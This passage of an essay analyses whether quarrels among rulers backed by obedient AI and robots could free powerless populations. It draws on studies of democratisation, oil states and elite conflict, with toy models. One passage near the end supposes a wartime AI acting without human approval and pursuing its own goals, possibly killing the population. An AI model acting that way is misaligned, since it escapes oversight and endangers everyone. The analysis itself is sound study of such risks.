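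| Force brought a regime down | Less than a fifth of the time |

Regimes that broke down without force did so through elections or because insiders changed the rules. Rulers who fought one another would bring down their regime by force, so the most relevant figure is less than a fifth. If ruling groups lasted twenty years on average, as in the earlier example, and one break-up in five freed the population, autocratic control would last a hundred years on average.

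The figure may be a poor guide to the effect of force itself. Geddes and colleagues point out that features of a country or its old regime may explain both why the regime fell violently and why democracy didn't follow. The figure also counts coups together with uprisings and foreign invasions.

Since the Cold War, democracy has followed the breakdown of autocracies more often than before, about two-thirds of the time after party regimes fell and about half the time after personalist ones did. Over the whole period, military regimes were the only major type to give way to democracy more often than to another autocracy. Military officers often handed over power, but AI-backed rulers are less likely to do so because they would have no military careers to return to.

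A ruler who is losing has a personal reason to prefer democracy. When democracy replaced an autocratic regime, 60% of the regime's leaders escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 27% when another autocracy replaced it. Part of this difference probably arises because leaders who negotiate their exit can also bargain for their safety. Still, an oligarch who expected his colleagues to kill him might well prefer democracy.

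### Why elites have shared power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites gave other people the vote to prevent revolution. The rich could have offered the poor money instead, but paying them once wouldn't have guaranteed that the payments would continue.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the poor are strong enough to revolt only one year in ten, and that a revolt would leave each of them $3,000 better off. The rich offer each of them $1,000 a year to stay quiet. The poor expect the payments to stop when the danger passes, so the offer is worth only $1,000 to each of them over ten years, and they revolt. If they had the vote, they could keep the payments going in the other nine years, which would make staying quiet worth $10,000 to each of them.

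The vote solves this commitment problem only if the rich can't take it away when there is no unrest. Rulers with obedient machines might be able to take it away, and they would have had little reason to grant it in the first place.

Przeworski's later study *Conquered or Granted?*, which uses data from the whole world since representative institutions began, finds strong support for the view that elites gave poorer classes the vote in response to revolutionary threats. Women seem to have gained the vote instead because politicians expected to benefit at elections. Those politicians already needed votes to win office, but AI-backed rulers would not.

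Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, show that an elite might extend the vote without being afraid of anyone. In their simplest example, with numbers filled in, a hundred citizens have $1 each, and fifty of them can vote. The government can spend all the money on sewers worth $3 to every citizen, or give it to particular voters. If one party promises sewers, the other can win by 33 votes to 17 by promising slightly more than $3 each to 33 voters and nothing to anyone else.

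If all hundred citizens could vote, 33 bribed voters would no longer be a majority, so both parties would promise sewers. The 17 voters who used to get nothing would gain, and the other 33 would lose almost nothing. Voters who didn't know which group they would be in would all favour extending the vote.

Lizzeri and Persico think this helps explain reform in nineteenth-century Britain, where cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32 and spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local governments paid for much of the new sewerage and clean water, and their share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890. Lizzeri and Persico don't rule out fear of revolt as another cause. Historians disagree about how serious that threat was, and Prince Albert wrote that the revolution had "ended in smoke" after a feared demonstration in 1848 fizzled out.

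This model is the most hopeful one for people whom AI has made useless, because those who gain the vote need no power of their own. But it needs a fairly large elite. If only ten of the hundred citizens could vote, they could take $10 each, and they would prefer that to sewers worth $3 to each of them. An elite of three rulers who wanted sewers could also agree to build them without extending the vote. Lizzeri and Persico also prove that if the public has no shared needs, the whole elite opposes extending the vote.

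Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that democracy comes mainly from conflict between economic elites. An autocrat can seize people's earnings, so groups that grow rich without political power want protection against the state. Suppose factory owners earn 100 and the ruling landowners take 40 of it. If a successful rebellion would let the owners keep all 100, and rebelling costs them 15, rebelling is worthwhile when their chance of winning is above 37.5%. If their income doubles and the landowners still take 40%, a chance above about 19% is enough. Their new wealth also makes them more likely to win.

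Ansell and Samuels therefore expect more democratisation where incomes are unequal, if the inequality comes from new industries. They compare China and Britain using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone earns the same to 1 when one person earns everything. China's was 0.24 in 1880, when almost everyone was poor, and Britain's was 0.51 in 1867, when it extended the vote to many urban workers. Their statistical tests across many more countries support the prediction. They expanded the theory into a book, *Inequality and Democratization* (2014).

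The theory might apply to AI if people outside the ruling group grew rich from robots and wanted protection from that group. But in the basic model, the newly rich win a partial democracy that gives them power, while the masses do nothing. Oligarchs could satisfy a few robot owners by admitting them to the oligarchy.

### What makes people worth courting

Divided rulers have wanted ordinary people on their side because people could fight, work, pay taxes and vote. The American Civil War, a split among white Americans, freed about four million enslaved people, partly because many Northerners hated slavery, but also because the Union needed soldiers and wanted to deprive the Confederacy of workers. About 180,000 black men served in the Union army. In March 1865, the Confederacy was desperate enough to authorise the enlistment of slaves too. After 1877, the federal government largely stopped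 protecting black voters in the South, and Southern states took the vote away from most of them.

Myerson's formula for who wins a fight gives a rough idea of what popular support is worth to a ruler. Suppose two rulers have 100 units of force each, and the population would add 50 to whichever side it joined. The formula's parameter s measures how decisive superior strength is. If s equals 1, a ruler wins 60% of the time with popular support and 40% of the time if his rival has it. He should be willing to give up as much as a third of the prize to get the population on his side. If automation reduced the population's contribution to 1 unit, he should be willing to give up only about 1%.

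The population would have a stronger position if small advantages decided wars. With s at 10, its single unit would be worth about 9% of the prize. But the ruler might get the same unit more cheaply by building more machines. He could also buy support with money, which AI would have made plentiful, and keep all his power. He would give up much more by letting the people remove him, and if he promised to let them, he could break the promise after winning.

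It is unclear how much fighting ability people would keep. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, links the rise of modern democracy to gunpowder, which made it harder for armoured aristocrats to put down revolts, and suggests robot soldiers may reverse this. One commenter replied that no number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out the people living there. Another thought this willingness was the crux of the dispute. A third doubted the post's history, arguing that archers, pikemen and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, long before modern democracy.

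Unlike labour and the taxes on it, votes could keep their value under AGI, because they don't depend on people doing anything better than a machine. If an AI army obeyed an elected government, voters would have real power even without jobs or weapons. But if a group had already subdued the population, the army would obey that group. Voters could then gain power only if the group's members agreed to hand the army over to an elected government, or lost control of it to someone who would.

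### What oil states suggest

Governments funded by oil already depend less on taxing their people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that states more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, which weakened demands for a say in government, and could spend more on patronage and security forces.

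In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding. Because oil states might have been autocratic for other reasons, the two followed countries over long periods, including years before some of them produced oil. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that most oil income had gone to foreign companies until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. They found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after that. If they are right, the danger comes from rulers controlling the income, and a country could automate its economy without the same effect if ownership stayed widely spread.

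Ordinary people can still hurt a government that needs little tax from them. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the shah. Full automation would remove this leverage, so judging from oil states may lead us to underestimate how badly the population would do under an AI-backed autocracy.

Kuwait is a more direct test of what a quarrel among rulers can do in an oil state. When the emir died in January 2006, his successor was too ill to take the oath, and branches of the ruling family disagreed about what to do. Parliament settled the dispute by voting to remove the successor. The royals turned to an elected body even though the state hardly needed its people's taxes. But the parliament already existed, and the ruling family stayed in power. In May 2024, a later emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution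 for up to four years.

### Acting before automation is complete

A split would help the population more if it came before machines had replaced soldiers and workers, because each faction would still need people to fight and work for it. Hadshar told Qureshi that AI might make the majority stronger for a time by helping large numbers of people coordinate quickly, though such tools could also help people plan a coup.

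Peter Turchin, who studies why societies break down, argues that discontented people also need leaders from a breakaway part of the elite to mount a revolution. He expects AI to create such leaders by taking jobs from graduates, and worries most about lawyers, a profession that produced Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. America had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010, and he cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. He expects AI to cause a large shock to society over about a decade.

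Turchin explains who might lead a revolt better than he explains how it would win against machines. An unemployed lawyer could organise a strike only while employers still needed the strikers. Unemployed engineers might be more dangerous to the rulers, because they would know how to disable the systems that replaced them. Turchin also says that having too many ambitious people with no prospects usually leads to revolution, civil war or both, so even a successful revolt might put a new autocrat in power.

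People who helped one faction win would also have to secure something lasting before machines replaced them. In the earlier example of the vote, the poor were strong one year in ten, but with automation approaching, they might never be strong again. A faction could promise them an income for life and stop paying once it had its robots. They would do better to demand joint control of the robots, but a ruler would resist this demand much more strongly.

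### Help from other rulers

Even if people had no power left, a foreign government might still help them. Foreign governments have sometimes freed other rulers' subjects for selfish reasons. France was an absolute monarchy when it helped the American colonists win independence, mainly to weaken Britain. In a split among rulers, a foreign power might support the faction that promised elections. But it could just as easily install a client ruler of its own, and if one government ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign rival to help.

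A member of the ruling group might also care about the population. Suppose each ruler has a one in five chance of caring enough to let the people in his share of the world govern themselves. With a single ruler, the chance that anyone will be free is 20%. With five rulers who each control a fifth of the world, the chance that at least one place will be free is about 67%, if their characters are independent. On average, 20% of the world is free in both cases, but a refuge is valuable if people can move to it.

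This argument favors rulers staying divided, though, and a fight would undo the benefit if one of them won everything. The caring ruler might win, but he might also be less ruthless than his rivals. Even if he won, his subjects would be free only if he gave them power they could use against him. If he only treated them well, they would still depend on his goodwill and his successor's.

### Rulers who want law for themselves

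The rulers might create courts and elections to protect themselves from one another, even if the people had no power. Any ruler who expected to lose a struggle for supreme power would readily agree that the winner should obey a court. Ansell and Samuels (2018), in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, point out that democracy can serve the economic interests of elites, who often influence how its institutions work.

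But rulers can have law among themselves without extending it to everyone else. Venice's nobles did so for five centuries. Geddes and colleagues classify South Africa before 1994 as an oligarchy because it held competitive elections while denying most of the population a vote. Black South Africans eventually won the vote, but the economy depended on their labour, and strikes and foreign sanctions pressured the government.

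Evenly matched rulers might let the public choose between them. If they settled disputes by voting among themselves, a rich member could bribe or threaten a few colleagues, but bribing millions of voters would be much harder. However, the rulers could instead ask an AI or a small panel of judges to decide, and most would probably find that less risky than an election.

The loser would have to accept the result. Przeworski argues in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* that a peaceful transition must not threaten the interests of people who can still reverse it. In the negotiations of 1902–07, Swedish Conservatives accepted a wider suffrage in exchange for proportional representation, which they thought would keep their opponents from winning a majority. Oligarchs might likewise want guarantees for their property. But as long as they kept private armies, they could cancel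 the bargain after any election they disliked. To make it last, they would have to put their machines under an authority that enforced election results against them. They would then face the difficulties of sharing an army, with the public also sharing control of it.

### When the fighting itself does the harm

The population could be worse off if the rulers fought than if they stayed united. Even with ordinary weapons, the fall of an autocracy has often led to more suffering. Geddes and colleagues note that long civil wars followed the overthrow of monarchies in Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan, and that of the eight autocratic monarchies that ended after 1945, only Nepal's gave way to democracy.

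Rulers with AI who go to war with each other might use engineered diseases or attack power and food supplies. Past conquerors usually wanted some of the population alive to farm and pay taxes, but a ruler with robots would lose little income if millions of his rival's subjects died. He would also gain little by killing them on purpose, so a war fought with precise strikes on data centres might leave most people unharmed. Nobody knows which kind of war is more likely.

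War could also cause the rulers to lose control of their AI. Each would be tempted to use a more capable system before testing it properly, and to let it act without waiting for his approval, because the slower side might lose. If a system then pursued its own goals, the autocracy would end, but the population would gain nothing and might not survive.

Whether people should hope for a split depends on how bad their lives are under stable rule. Let freedom be worth 100 to a person, death 0, and life under the autocracy v. Suppose a war among the rulers has a probability f of freeing the population and d of killing it, and otherwise leaves things as they were. People gain from the war, on average, if

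f × (100 − v) > d × v.

If life under the autocracy is fairly comfortable and v is 80, people gain from the war only if freedom is more than four times as likely as death. If f, the chance of freedom, were one in five, slightly more than the historical rate after forced collapses, a 5% chance of death would be enough to cancel the expected gain. If life is miserable and v is 20, people gain even if death is almost four times as likely as freedom. The formula leaves out future generations, who would also benefit from freedom but would never exist if the war killed everyone.

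### What would show that popular support still matters

The clearest sign that a split among rulers can free the ruled would be a faction in a highly automated state giving up real power to win over the public during a quarrel. Speeches and cash payments would be weaker evidence, since politicians might keep courting the public out of habit. A losing faction's offer of binding elections, or of control over some of the army, would be stronger evidence if its rivals then had to match it. If losing factions turned instead to engineers, chip makers or foreign governments, that would suggest the public no longer had much to give them.

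Researchers could also look for earlier signs by comparing strikes in highly automated industries with strikes elsewhere, to see whether employers still lose much output and make concessions. They could study whether armies that rely on drones and robots can hold hostile territory with fewer soldiers, and without killing or expelling the people who live there. If strikes stopped hurting employers and small robot forces could hold a hostile city, rulers who fell out would have much less reason to seek the support of ordinary people, as Cleisthenes did.
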